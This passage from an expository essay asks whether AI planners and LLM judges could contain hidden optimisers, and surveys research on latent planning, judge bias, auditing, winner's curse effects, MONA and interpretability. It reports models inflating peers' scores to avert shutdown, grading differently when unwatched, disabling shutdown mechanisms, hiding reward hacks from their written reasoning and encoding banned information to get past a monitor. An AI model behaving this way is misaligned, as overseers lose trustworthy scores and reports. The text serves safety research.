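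A language model can do some work in each forward pass that it never writes down, and newer designs may extend that work. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth" to work outside the usual sequence of reasoning steps. The term generally describes a network that runs some of its layers repeatedly before producing the next word, much as the Sokoban network runs its layers three times at each step of the game. Such a network could run a longer search without writing any of it down.

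### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming couplets are a convenient test of what a language model plans within a forward pass. After "She felt a sudden sense of fright", a model might write "and hoped that dawn would end the night". It could have settled on the sound of "night" before starting the second line, or found a rhyme only when it reached the end.

*What's the plan?* (2026) distinguishes forward planning, in which a model writing a rhyme represents the rhyming word in advance, from backward planning, in which that word affects the words before it. The same distinction applies to answering questions, where a model that has settled on "elephant" should write "an" before it. The paper reports evidence of such planning in 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and mechanisms similar to those that Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had found in the company's Haiku model.

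A probe may predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the end of the first line, but the model might not use that information. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore uses a stricter test, activation patching, which the experiments on Leela also used. A point counts as a causally active planning site only if patching in activations there from a run heading for a different rhyme substantially redirects the output towards that rhyme.

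*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports a related intervention on the open-weight Qwen-3 models. The researchers multiplied the activations of features for the original rhyme by −3 and those of features for another rhyme by 7, which changed the rhyme in the larger models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They then removed the intervention and gave the models the words written on the way to the new rhyme. The models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so the words in between had done little to prepare for the new one. The paper concludes that the models plan forward but not backward. This fits poorly with *What's the plan?*, which defines implicit planning as requiring both. The two studies used different models and measures, so each could be right about the models it tested.

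Holding a rhyme in the activations is look-ahead, like Leela's use of a later move's landing square. A search would also compare several endings, such as "night" and "light", by some criterion, perhaps how well each fits the meaning. Changing one rhyme into another does not show that the model makes such a comparison.

Rhymes are also unusually easy to find. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) looked for planning in small transformers with a tool that breaks activations down into simpler features. Groups of rhyming words had their own features, probably because poetry is common on the web. Putting the rhyme words in HTML bold tags raised the rhyming rate from 78% to 81%. The researchers found no comparable features for code types or cooking, so they could not run the same test there, but the paper cautions that the models may still plan in those areas. A judge's plans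 for a delivery schedule could be just as hard to find.

### Judges that prefer their own work

Judges can make many mistakes without having an objective. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports that judges overrate code with tidy structure and descriptive comments, and miss faults that only appear when the code runs. In one case, the judge gave 4 out of 5 to a program that a human expert gave 2. In another, the judge failed an AI agent for not flagging a punctuation error in a contract, even though the agent had correctly picked out a clause that would lock the customer in for three years.

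A judge that favours its own answers looks more like a component with its own interest. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) calls this self-preference and reviews several proposed causes, including a judge's ability to recognise its own writing. But a strong model may also rate its answers highly because they are better. If a judge prefers its own answers to a rival's in 70% of comparisons and careful human judges prefer them in 64%, only the remaining 6 percentage points could be bias.

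Familiar wording could explain some of that remainder, since a judge may prefer text it can easily predict. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examines this in judges that score related models' outputs but never their own. It measures the probability each judge assigns to the words of each response, then checks how much of the preference for a model family remains after controlling for that probability.

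*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having judges assess selections that models had made. Self-preference was no longer significant once the analysis controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge. In a second experiment, the bias returned when labels attributed the work to the judge itself or to another model.

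An association between the label "yours" and approval would be enough to produce this result, and human writing contains many examples of people defending their own work. A judge that was searching for ways to reach a goal would have to represent the consequences of different scores. Changing those consequences should then change the score it gives, even if the work and its label stay the same.

### Judges that know what depends on the score

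Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, told judges what consequences their verdicts would have. Three open-weight models each judged the same 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe under four conditions, for a total of 18,240 judgments. One condition mentioned no consequences. The other three each added a passage describing one consequence: low-scoring models would be retrained, low-scoring models would be permanently shut down, or high-scoring models would be released to millions of users. The table shows how often the judges flagged borderline-harmful responses to prompts from HarmBench, a safety benchmark.

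| Judge | No stakes | Retraining | Shutdown | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

These were among the largest effects. The judges flagged 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points fewer responses with stakes than without, averaged over all response types on two safety benchmarks.

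Gupta and colleagues had expected judges to be stricter when the model might be deployed, since a harmful model would reach more people. They interpret the leniency as a trained tendency to avoid conflict, not as reasoning about consequences. The deployment result is evidence against a judge that aims to protect users, but a judge that aimed to help the model under review would also have been lenient in all three conditions.

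Other results make a protective goal less likely. The threat of shutdown produced no more leniency than the threat of retraining, with average drops of 2.6 and 3.0 points. On MT-Bench, a test of general answer quality, DeepSeek-V3 flagged refusals 66.3% of the time when shutdown was at stake, compared with 55.0% otherwise. The experiment also had no condition in which the added passage mentioned no stakes, so any extra talk of evaluation may cause part of the effect. Telling judges that a high score leads to shutdown would be a more informative test. A judge protecting the other model should then become stricter, while a judge that is lenient whenever the stakes seem high should not.

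Some newer models come closer to pursuing an outcome. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all the frontier models it tested acted to protect another model, although nobody had given them that goal. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), models acting as critics raised the scores of weak peers to keep them above a shutdown threshold. In some cases they appeared to grade accurately when they believed people were watching and to change the scores when they believed nobody was.

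A fixed habit of generous marking would not explain why models graded differently when they were watched. Models also protected their peers in other ways, such as disabling shutdown mechanisms, and we would expect a model with a goal to pursue it by several means. Even so, a model could have learned this whole pattern, including how to act when watched, from stories about loyalty and secrecy.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs* describes a replication in which a low score would get a human employee fired instead of getting an AI model shut down. The four models tested were no more protective of AI peers than of people, which suggests a general reluctance to give harmful scores rather than loyalty to other AIs. Researchers could change the pass mark to test whether a judge chooses scores for their effects. If it gives weak work a 6 when the pass mark is 5 and an 8 when the pass mark is 7, it is probably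 taking the consequences into account, whereas a 7 in both cases may only reflect lenient grading.

### Looking for planted behaviours

Researchers can test an audit more easily if they have planted the behaviour it is supposed to find. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 language models with 14 different hidden behaviours. The researchers instilled the behaviours using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, and combined each method with two levels of adversarial training. Without further measures, models trained by these methods sometimes readily confessed, unlike a model that was good at hiding something.

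An investigator agent, a language model with auditing tools, then tried to identify what each model was hiding. It succeeded most often with tools that use only the target model's responses, not its activations. Conversation can therefore reveal a good deal about a hidden behaviour, but correctly identifying the behaviour does not show how the target produces it. A model trained on example conversations may have learned the behaviour as a habit, without pursuing an objective or comparing options.

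The planted behaviours are also easier cases than a mesa-optimiser that arose accidentally. The researchers trained directly for the behaviour and know it is there, whereas an objective that nobody chose might affect behaviour only in conditions nobody has thought to test. For a judge, those conditions could include a particular planner, a pass mark, or a belief that its scores will determine what happens to another model.

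### Training on written reasoning

Training can make it harder to find a hidden goal by reading a language model's reasoning, even if the model does much of its search in writing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacks was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacks are ways of earning a high score without doing the task as intended.

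Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common during training, while terms related to hacking became 61% less common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the grading process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that training pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

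Training could have produced this behaviour without the model planning to deceive anyone. If training penalises reasoning that mentions a shortcut, an attempt can avoid the penalty by not taking the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it. The second option keeps whatever reward the shortcut earned, so gradient descent can make unmentioned shortcuts more common. If the model did no planning, the search for a way round the penalty would have taken place in training.

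A simple calculation shows how much less a clean record of reasoning was worth by the end. Let *h* be the share of solutions that contain a hack and *s* the share of hacks that go unmentioned. If honest solutions never mention a hack, the probability that a solution with clean reasoning contains one is

$$P(\text{hack} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{hs}{hs + 1 - h}$$

When *h* is 20%, clean reasoning lowers the probability of a hack to 2.7% at the initial rate of silence, but only to 8.3% at the final rate. It is still some evidence of an honest solution, but much weaker than before.

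Some models also have considerable control over what they write in their reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored very highly on CoTControl, a benchmark of this ability that did not exist when Google released the model. A high score makes it less reassuring when a model's reasoning shows no sign of a problem, though it does not mean that the model uses the ability to hide anything.

A model's written reasoning can omit an influence even without a penalty. Gupta and colleagues searched 4,560 of DeepSeek-R1's written assessments for signs that the judge had considered the stakes, and found none. The search terms included "consequence" and "production", which should appear by chance in thousands of discussions of harmful requests, so the search itself may have been faulty. If the count is correct, a simple bias explains it at least as well as a concealed goal does, because a bias can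 affect the judge's assessments without any deliberation that would appear in its reasoning.

Google could count silent hacks because the solutions contained signs of hacking. But a judge may output only a number, and a score of 6 looks the same whether it came from an honest assessment, a bias or a search for the score that would keep another model running.

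## Can a planner and an evaluator form an optimiser together?

Suppose inspectors examine the warehouse planner and its judge separately. The planner proposes ordinary schedules, the judge scores nearly all of them accurately, and neither contains a search for anything harmful. But if the planner writes 100 schedules and a program uses the one with the highest score, the whole system is choosing among options, and its criterion is whatever the judge actually measures, including the judge's mistakes.

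Paul Christiano and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture agreed in a 2022 discussion that a model with something as simple as pencil and paper could in principle work to disempower people even if nothing inside the model represented that goal. A planner and an evaluator could go wrong together because the planner tends to choose plans that the evaluator misjudges, because the evaluator's scores affect its own training data, because the planner has aims of its own, or because the two share parameters.

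### The best of 100 worthless plans

Suppose 100 plans are all worth 0, and an evaluator adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1 to each score. The average score will be close to 0, but the highest will be about 2.5. The system picks the plan with that score and overestimates its value by about 2.5, although no component has a hidden aim.

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the general rule. The winner's score is too high by the size of the noise multiplied by $m_N$, the average maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. This is about 1 for four plans, 2 for 30 and 2.5 for 100. If the plans also differ in true worth, the average overestimate is

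$$\sqrt{V(1-\lambda)}\; m_N$$

where *V* is the variance of the errors and λ is the share of the variation in scores that reflects true worth. If true worth also has a standard deviation of 1, λ is 0.5, and the best of 100 plans scores 3.55 on average but is worth 1.77. Choosing the highest score still finds a better plan than choosing at random, but half of the apparent gain is error.

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes a statistical correction that pulls each score towards a prior estimate of how good such plans usually are. In this example, halving every score would make the winning plan's score correct on average. The correction requires a good estimate of the noise, and it doesn't change which plan wins if every score is equally noisy.

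The effect can be large. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had small language models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions, the final version's score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy on 600 separate questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. They also suspect that a version with a lucky score is hard for later, better versions to displace, though they did not isolate this effect.

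Consistent errors in the evaluator can make the pair behave like an optimiser, even though the planner only proposes schedules and the evaluator only scores them. If the evaluator always overrates confident wording, the system will dispatch confidently worded schedules every time, as if it were optimising for them. Random errors don't have this effect, because the top-scoring schedule is wrong in a different way each time.

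Training a planner on an evaluator's scores can strengthen such an error. *Cooper* (2025) describes a language model that was trained on maths problems using the scores of a fixed reward model. Around step 120, its rewards jumped to nearly 1.0 while its accuracy on test problems fell from 58% to below 52%. Gradient descent had produced a model that earned high scores without correct answers, and the model need not have searched for a way to do this itself.

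### Scores that affect their own evidence

In a training loop, the planner's choices also determine what the evaluator learns next. Suppose the warehouse's lorries can take an inland road worth 10 or a coastal road worth 12. If the evaluator overrates the coastal road at 15, the planner tries it and the results correct the score. If the evaluator underrates it at 8, the planner keeps to the inland road and gets no results that would correct the score. An inspector who compared scores with past results would find no error, because the evaluator is right about the only road the lorries use.

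Byrnes remarks that temporal-difference learning acts on a score before updating it, and this applies here. Another example in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* shows how this can make predictions drift. Investors secretly watch a model that is learning to predict share prices. When it expects a price to rise, they buy, which pushes the price up. When it expects a fall, they do nothing, because they dislike betting on falls.

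Suppose prices rise 50% of the time when the investors don't buy and 80% of the time when they do. Predictions of a rise, which lead the investors to buy, will be right 80% of the time, while predictions of a fall will be right only 50% of the time. Training will gradually stop the model from predicting falls. The loop makes the model's forecasts self-fulfilling even if the model has no representation of the investors and no goal of raising prices.

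Byrnes suggests three ways to prevent this. People can wait to look at the model's predictions until it has stopped learning. They can look but keep the effects of their actions out of its later data. Or they can tell the model what they did, so that it can learn that the purchases raised the price. Only the last suits an evaluator that keeps learning while a planner uses its scores. It would not fix the error about the coastal road, because nobody collects the evidence in that case.

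In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested whether learning systems exploit their influence on their own inputs. A content recommender, for example, can change its users' preferences or drive some users away. Q-learning, a temporal-difference method that estimates the value of each action, sometimes failed the tests by exploiting this influence, and so did meta-learning, in which one training process adjusts another. Both passed once the researchers applied a countermeasure. The results are direct evidence that systems can learn to exploit such influence, but the test environments were deliberately simple.

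### Planners that aim at the score

All of these cases can arise without the planner looking for the evaluator's mistakes, but Alex Turner argues that a planner whose main aim is a high score will look for them. In his example, a mother wants her child to work hard at school. She could make the child care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would rate as working hard. Either child would behave well at first. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly gives higher ratings to plans that involve the teacher. The child who cares about ratings starts to spend more time near the teacher, and finds stranger ways to raise the rating as it grows cleverer. The child who cares about working hard has no reason to look for ways to raise the rating.

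Turner calls the second design "grader optimisation". He is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against a planner of similar intelligence, and he recommends abandoning such designs. His argument is about what a planner aims at once it has been trained. Training a planner on scores does not by itself make the scores its aim, as Turner also argued in the exchange with Gwern.

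Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, questioned the distinction. Turner had sketched a program meant to avoid the problem. It repeatedly changes a plan, predicts the consequences, and keeps the change if an internal evaluator detects more diamonds in the predicted outcome. Shah pointed out that this program also selects plans by an evaluator's output.

The two then discussed a plan to study the diamond evaluator and trick it into giving a high number. An evaluator that counts diamonds in the predicted outcome should reject this plan, because the trick produces no diamonds, but one that predicts the diamond evaluator's output would approve it. Shah therefore suggested that deliberate trickery requires both a planner that looks for tricks and an evaluator that approves them.

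Turner disagreed, saying that the evaluator that approves the plan is tricking a different module, not itself. He argued that the planner would differ too, because rewards for high outputs from the diamond evaluator would have trained it to think of such tricks. Shah replied that the argument then depended on how each system had been trained, which Turner's comparison of designs had left out. Turner admitted that he had no satisfactory definition of a grader-optimiser, and they continued to disagree about how much harder such a system would be to make safe.

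The example of the 100 worthless plans shows that a system can select plans that its evaluator overrates even when neither component is complicit. Complicity matters when the plan is to tamper with the evaluator, because an honest evaluator that understood the plan would give it a low score. AlphaZero's tree search can favour positions that the network overrates, but it can't plan to make the network overrate them, because no chess move in a match changes the network.

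### A planner that knows more than its evaluator

An evaluator that accurately reflects the intended reward on familiar plans may still give a high score to a bad plan that it can't interpret. A participant in an online discussion with Byrnes raised this possibility for a design in which a "thought generator" produces thoughts, including plans, and a learned value function scores them. The participant imagined a mesa-optimiser inside the thought generator that had its own aims, understood its situation, and reasoned in ways the value function mostly could not detect. It could propose plans that served its aims and also scored well.

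Byrnes thought this unlikely, just as he doubted that AlphaGo's network contained a second planner. He added that programmers would design a world model to search through plausible descriptions of the world, not through arbitrary computer programs, which could include complete planners.

The participant then suggested a more gradual route. Asking "what are my goals here?" often leads to better plans, so the value function learns to score that thought highly. If the thought generator's forecasts of how well a plan will meet those goals are more accurate than the value function's scores, the value function learns to copy the forecasts. Eventually the thought generator does most of the optimising, guided by goals that it stores as beliefs, and the value function's scores merely reflect its conclusions.

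Byrnes describes the value function as roughly adding up a thought's good and bad associations without understanding the thought. A plan to fetch sweets might get +3 for the sweets and −4 for standing up when tired, for a total of −1. If the thought left out standing up, the plan would score +3. A planner could therefore get a plan past such an evaluator by describing it selectively. In a human example from Turner, a desire for a golden laptop leads the buyer to see the purchase as a way to stimulate the economy, which appeals to their altruism.

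No experiment described here has found a planner that accidentally developed its own aims and misled its evaluator to pursue them. The argument also assumes both that such aims arise and that the planner can predict what the evaluator will miss. Selective description alone requires weaker assumptions, because training could reward it as a habit.

### Two outputs of one model

One way to keep a planner from having information its evaluator lacks is to make them parts of the same model. Christiano described such a design to Alfour. The planning output is trained on people's judgments of the consequences of its plans. A second output, the supervisor, is trained to answer questions accurately and helps people make those judgments. Both outputs receive the same data, and training adjusts the shared layers to improve both.

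Alfour doubted that the supervisor could assess dangerous plans unlike any it had seen in training. Christiano asked what would allow the planner to handle such plans but not the supervisor. But his research focused on cases where the planner implicitly understands a consequence and the supervisor doesn't use that knowledge in its answers. Sharing layers between the planner and supervisor doesn't rule this out. In the AlphaZero-style networks for tic-tac-toe, the value output sometimes predicted a loss where the policy output had found a win.

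Sharing parts of a network can also make the evaluator easier to exploit. *CoRe* (2026) describes a video generator and a reward model that share a backbone, the main body of the network. The training signal reaches the generator through the same features that the reward model uses. When the reward model stayed fixed, the generator quickly learned to exploit it and the videos collapsed. To prevent this, *CoRe* proposes continually retraining the reward model on the generator's latest videos.

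*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) argues that a shared backbone can instead leave less room for exploitation. Its proof concerns a model with an actor, a judge and an editor. If a change to the shared parameters would make the judge or editor worse at its task, training resists that change. The actor can then exploit its reward only through its own output stage, or through backbone changes that don't affect the other two roles. Suppose the backbone has 1,000,000 parameters and the actor's output stage has 1,000. If the other roles constrain the whole backbone, the actor can change in only 1,000 independent directions, compared with 1,001,000 for a separate actor of the same size.

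The two results are compatible because the proof assumes that the judge's own training continues to constrain the backbone, whereas the fixed reward model received no correction as the generator's videos moved away from those it could judge. The proof also covers only small changes to the parameters. Even under its assumptions, an error in the shared layers could lead the planner to produce a bad schedule and the judge to rate it highly, if no training example exposed the error. Researchers have observed exploitation with a shared backbone, but the idea that two outputs might use a shared backbone to coordinate towards a hidden goal still rests only on argument.

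### Separate training and its limits

An evaluator trained separately from the planner shares no layers with it but may still make the same mistakes. Arbuzov calculates that twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 reduce bias only as well as 1.1 independent judges would, but their random noise falls to 0.29 of a single judge's. The panel is much more consistent than a single judge but almost as biased, which could make its verdicts look more trustworthy than they are. Language models trained on the same data may form such a panel.

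A separate evaluator can also go out of date as the planner changes. In the maths experiment, updating the reward model together with the planner kept rewards around 0.5 and raised test accuracy to 58.05%. But the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a planner and evaluator that adapt too closely to each other can settle on shared shortcuts. As with the unanchored chess evaluator, agreement between the two does not show that either is right, so the survey recommends using outside preference data or an adversary that looks for flaws.

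### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to break part of the loop between planner and evaluator. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it. MONA credits an action *a* in state *s* only with its immediate reward $r^I$ and an overseer's approval $r^A$:

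$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \left[\, r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \,\right]$$

The overseer's approval reflects how useful they expect the action to be later. It must not depend on what actually happens, whereas a value function that satisfies the Bellman equation for the planner's behaviour does depend on it. Training therefore does not reward the planner for creating a situation in which its later scores will be too high.

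In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. For example, it might test only an empty list, for which the right answer is 0, and then write a program that always returns 0. When trained with MONA instead, the model scored lower on its own tests, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

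In another experiment, the model had to remove the applicant's nationality from a loan application and then decide on the loan using only the rewritten version. Nationality perfectly predicted the right decision in this artificial data, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to hide the nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Under MONA, changing the nationality made almost no difference to the results. The experiment shows that training can coordinate two steps to get past an evaluator that checks one of them.

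MONA's protection disappears if approval depends on outcomes. When the researchers based approval on how a frozen copy of the decision-maker would complete the task, the model went back to encoding nationality. MONA also can't prevent tricks that need only one step, such as a program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers. Choosing the best of 100 schedules by their scores is also a single step. If a planner already has its own aims, MONA removes a training incentive to pursue them over several steps, but the planner may still do so.

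MONA has another weakness, which Lindner, one of its designers, discussed in AXRP's *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*. An overseer may correctly foresee a good result without seeing that the planner will reach it improperly. The host gave an example from Richard Ngo, in which an overseer approves the opening of a book because the finished book will sell well, but doesn't realise that it will be propaganda. The problem wouldn't arise if the overseer foresaw too little to give the opening special credit, or enough to object to it. Lindner agreed that MONA fails in this case but thought such cases uncommon. MONA also gives up some good strategies that people can't understand in advance, perhaps including AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol.

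A trained evaluator may struggle to supply the approval. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used a grid game in which an agent can block a camera and then score twice. In the original results, the agent cheated this way in 91.5% of cases with ordinary reinforcement learning and in none with MONA and exact approval. With Heath's best trained approval model, the agent never cheated, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under exact approval. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may not have learned enough to cheat.

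### Parts that cannot coordinate

In one post, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) sets a stricter condition for inspecting a system piece by piece. It rejects checking a network one neuron at a time, because deception can arise from the way neurons interact even though no single neuron can be deceptive. Each piece must therefore be harmless by itself and also unable to coordinate with the others towards a bad outcome. One way to make this precise is to require that the pieces be simple and independent, so that learning about one doesn't change the analyst's estimate of another.

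The post illustrates independence by assigning each integer +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate the average over all integers up to 2³⁰, or about a billion. If we check 1,000 of them and find 520 values of +1 and 480 of −1, ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 0.04, on the assumption that the unchecked integers resemble the checked ones. ARC's method starts from an estimate of 0 and treats every value as independent, so the 1,000 results shift the estimate by only 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. Similarly, an analyst could not infer from a model's good behaviour on tested inputs that it behaves well on untested ones.

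A planner and an evaluator are poor candidates for such independent pieces. Both are complex, and training each on targets defined by the other can make their errors depend on each other. An analysis that met ARC's condition would probably have to divide the pair differently and account for how a mistaken score changes the plans that the evaluator receives next. Nobody can do this yet for a realistic system. According to the post, ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example of identifying the structure that training has put into a network and using it to improve such estimates.

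## What evidence would establish or exclude a hidden optimiser?

For the warehouse judge to contain a hidden optimiser that works against its designers, four separate claims have to be true:

- The judge runs a search.
- The search has an objective.
- The objective differs from the one the designers intended.
- The search affects what the whole system does.

Each claim needs its own evidence. To show that the judge searches, researchers would have to find alternative schedules represented inside it and show that comparing them determines the score. To identify the objective, they would have to find the quantity the judge uses to rank the alternatives, alter it, and see the ranking change as predicted. To tell whether that objective differs from the intended standard, they would need cases where the two favour different schedules, such as when a confidently worded schedule leads to late deliveries.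 To measure the effect on the system, they could disable the search and check whether the warehouse still dispatches the same schedules.

Some of these claims can be true without the others. Leela's network found checkmates that its last layers discarded, so a component can compute something that never reaches its output. A component can also search for plans that meet somebody else's objective. For example, a judge that predicts how a dishonest haulier would exploit a schedule may have to work out the haulier's best plan, which would make its scores more useful to the designers.

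### Behaviour

A simple behavioural test is to give the system extra thinking time. The Sokoban network solved more levels when it could wait before moving, whereas a store of finished answers would gain nothing from waiting. With a language model, researchers can pad the prompt with filler, such as a count from 1 to 300, which gives the model more positions to compute on before it answers. Better answers might be a false positive, because the altered prompt may resemble texts in which people answer carefully. The test can also miss a planner that does not benefit from the extra time. The Sokoban network does plan routes, but waiting did not help it with large zigzag levels.

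Unfamiliar tasks can reveal what a system pursues when its usual habits no longer fit. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B text maps of small mazes and compared its moves with the shortest route to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. With no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key.

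Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, an observer who concluded that it had acquired the goal of collecting keys would be reporting a false positive. A false negative is just as easy to produce, because an agent that lacks ability can look as if it lacks a goal. For example, the model made more mistakes in larger mazes, although its instructions stayed the same.

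Arghal and colleagues review earlier measures of goal-directedness, which address part of this problem. One measures how well a proposed utility function predicts an agent's behaviour. Another compares what the agent achieves with what its abilities would allow. Neither would expose a component that recognises tests and behaves well in all of them.

### Probes

An agent can also pursue the right goal but make wrong moves because it represents its surroundings incorrectly. To check for this, Arghal and colleagues tried to read the maze from the model's activations. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, identified 39.1% of the squares correctly in 11×11 mazes. A small neural network reading the same activations identified 75.7%. Using only the linear probe would have given a false negative for much of the map.

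On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the decoded one, so many of the model's mistakes may have come from an inaccurate map of the maze. But the real maze still predicted the model's moves better: 87% of them were correct in the real maze, against 82.5% in the decoded one. Some of the matches would also occur by chance, because two of the four directions often lead towards the goal on an open map.

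Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) studied planning more directly in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained four kinds of agent on Sokoban for 25 million steps each. Two plan explicitly. MuZero uses tree search, and Thinker uses a learned procedure for trying out moves in a world model. The third was a DRC like the one Guez and colleagues introduced. The fourth, IMPALA, was an ordinary network without memory, which they classed as a non-planner because such agents usually do badly at planning tasks.

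A separate network then predicted the agent's next five moves, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five were right. One version of the network received only the current position and move. The other also received the agent's inner state, which was the most visited line of play for MuZero, the imagined lines for Thinker, the memory for the DRC and a late layer for IMPALA. With 50,000 training examples, adding the inner state raised accuracy from 40% to 87% for MuZero and by a similar amount for Thinker. The gain was moderate for the DRC and IMPALA.

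The inner state of the supposed non-planner therefore helped too. Chung and colleagues suggest that the activations might contain plans, or might describe the level in a form that is easier to learn from than the raw picture. The predictor included a three-layer transformer, so it could have worked out some of the moves itself. Bush and colleagues later reduced this risk by using much smaller probes.

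IMPALA may not have been a true non-planner. The label was based on how such agents usually perform, and the FAR.AI researchers later read a long-term plan from another Sokoban network that had no memory. It is also uncertain whether the DRC was a planner, because it was trained for far fewer steps than the original's billion.

A second test was to predict whether the agent would step on a randomly chosen blue square within five moves. The inner states of the DRC and IMPALA did not help with this prediction, probably because the colour had no effect on reward and the networks could ignore it. A probe can therefore fail because its target is something the planner does not need to represent.

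Chung and colleagues also predicted the DRC's and IMPALA's moves without reading their inner states, by running each agent in a learned copy of the game. When the copy was accurate, this worked even better than reading the explicit planners' plans. It worked for IMPALA too, so being able to predict an agent several moves ahead is no evidence that the agent plans.

### Causal interventions

If researchers change a plan inside a network and the agent follows the new plan, that is good evidence that the plan exists and affects behaviour. But a strong enough disturbance can also change behaviour by accident. In the Sokoban experiments, random changes to the first layer, made as a comparison, sent the agent along the intended route in about a third of the levels. Without that comparison, such accidents would have counted as successes.

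The experiments on GPT-OSS-20B show how an intervention can miss information that a model uses. Arghal and colleagues patched in activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was elsewhere in the maze. The model's moves changed only when they patched all the layers at once, either at the words describing the maze or just before the answer. Patching a single layer at the positions where the probes had decoded the map did not change the moves. The information may have reached the answer by several routes, so changing it on one route left the others intact.

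Changing a plan also does not reveal the objective behind it, which takes a change to the criterion alone.

### An optimiser written out in full

Full reverse engineering means working out what algorithm a network's weights implement. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, did this for small transformers that predict the next element of a numerical sequence. Each sequence was produced by a different hidden rule, which in the simplest tasks multiplied each element by a fixed matrix to get the next. To predict well, the network has to estimate the rule from the earlier elements.

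Von Oswald and colleagues proposed that the network makes this estimate by running gradient descent within its forward pass, on the objective

$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'}\|^2$$

Here $s_{t'}$ is an element of the sequence and Φ is the current estimate of the rule. Φ exists only in the network's activations and starts over with each sequence.

Suppose the sequence is 1, 2, 4 and the hidden rule is doubling. If Φ starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1, one step of gradient descent raises Φ to 1, a second to 1.5 and a third to 1.75. The predictions for the next number are 4, 6 and 7, which approach the true value of 8. If each layer carries out one step, a deeper network will predict better.

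They first proved that a simplified attention layer with suitable weights performs exactly one such step. They then trained a single layer only to predict the next element, and it learned nearly those weights. They also compared standard transformers of three and seven layers with three and seven steps of a refined version of the algorithm. As the sequence got longer, the error fell almost identically in both. They had tuned the algorithm to predict well, not to imitate the networks, so the match was not built in.

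Other evidence fits the same account. The first layer copies each element's predecessor into its position, creating the pairs that the calculation needs. Given a list of unrelated questions and answers, the trained networks also paired each answer with the next question. Their error curve resembled that of a standard least-squares method applied to the same wrong pairs. A rival explanation, in which the network finds the most similar earlier element and copies what followed it, fits less well. That method gets much worse as the elements gain dimensions, and it relies on a strongly nonlinear form of attention that the later layers did not show.

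Even here, the analysts nearly got a false negative. In a simplified six-layer network, they could replace the 3,200 parameters of each attention head with a 16-parameter formula and lose almost no accuracy. But they still found the formula hard to interpret as an optimiser and went back to using probes. Someone without their hypothesis could have had an exact, compact description of the network and not recognised what it was doing.

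These small networks support three of the four claims about as well as any experiment has. They run an optimisation process, researchers can write down its objective, and its result determines the output. But the objective is prediction error on the sequence so far, the same kind of error that training penalised. The process also chooses among estimates of a rule rather than actions, so these networks provide no evidence of an unintended objective.

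### Does the result apply to language models?

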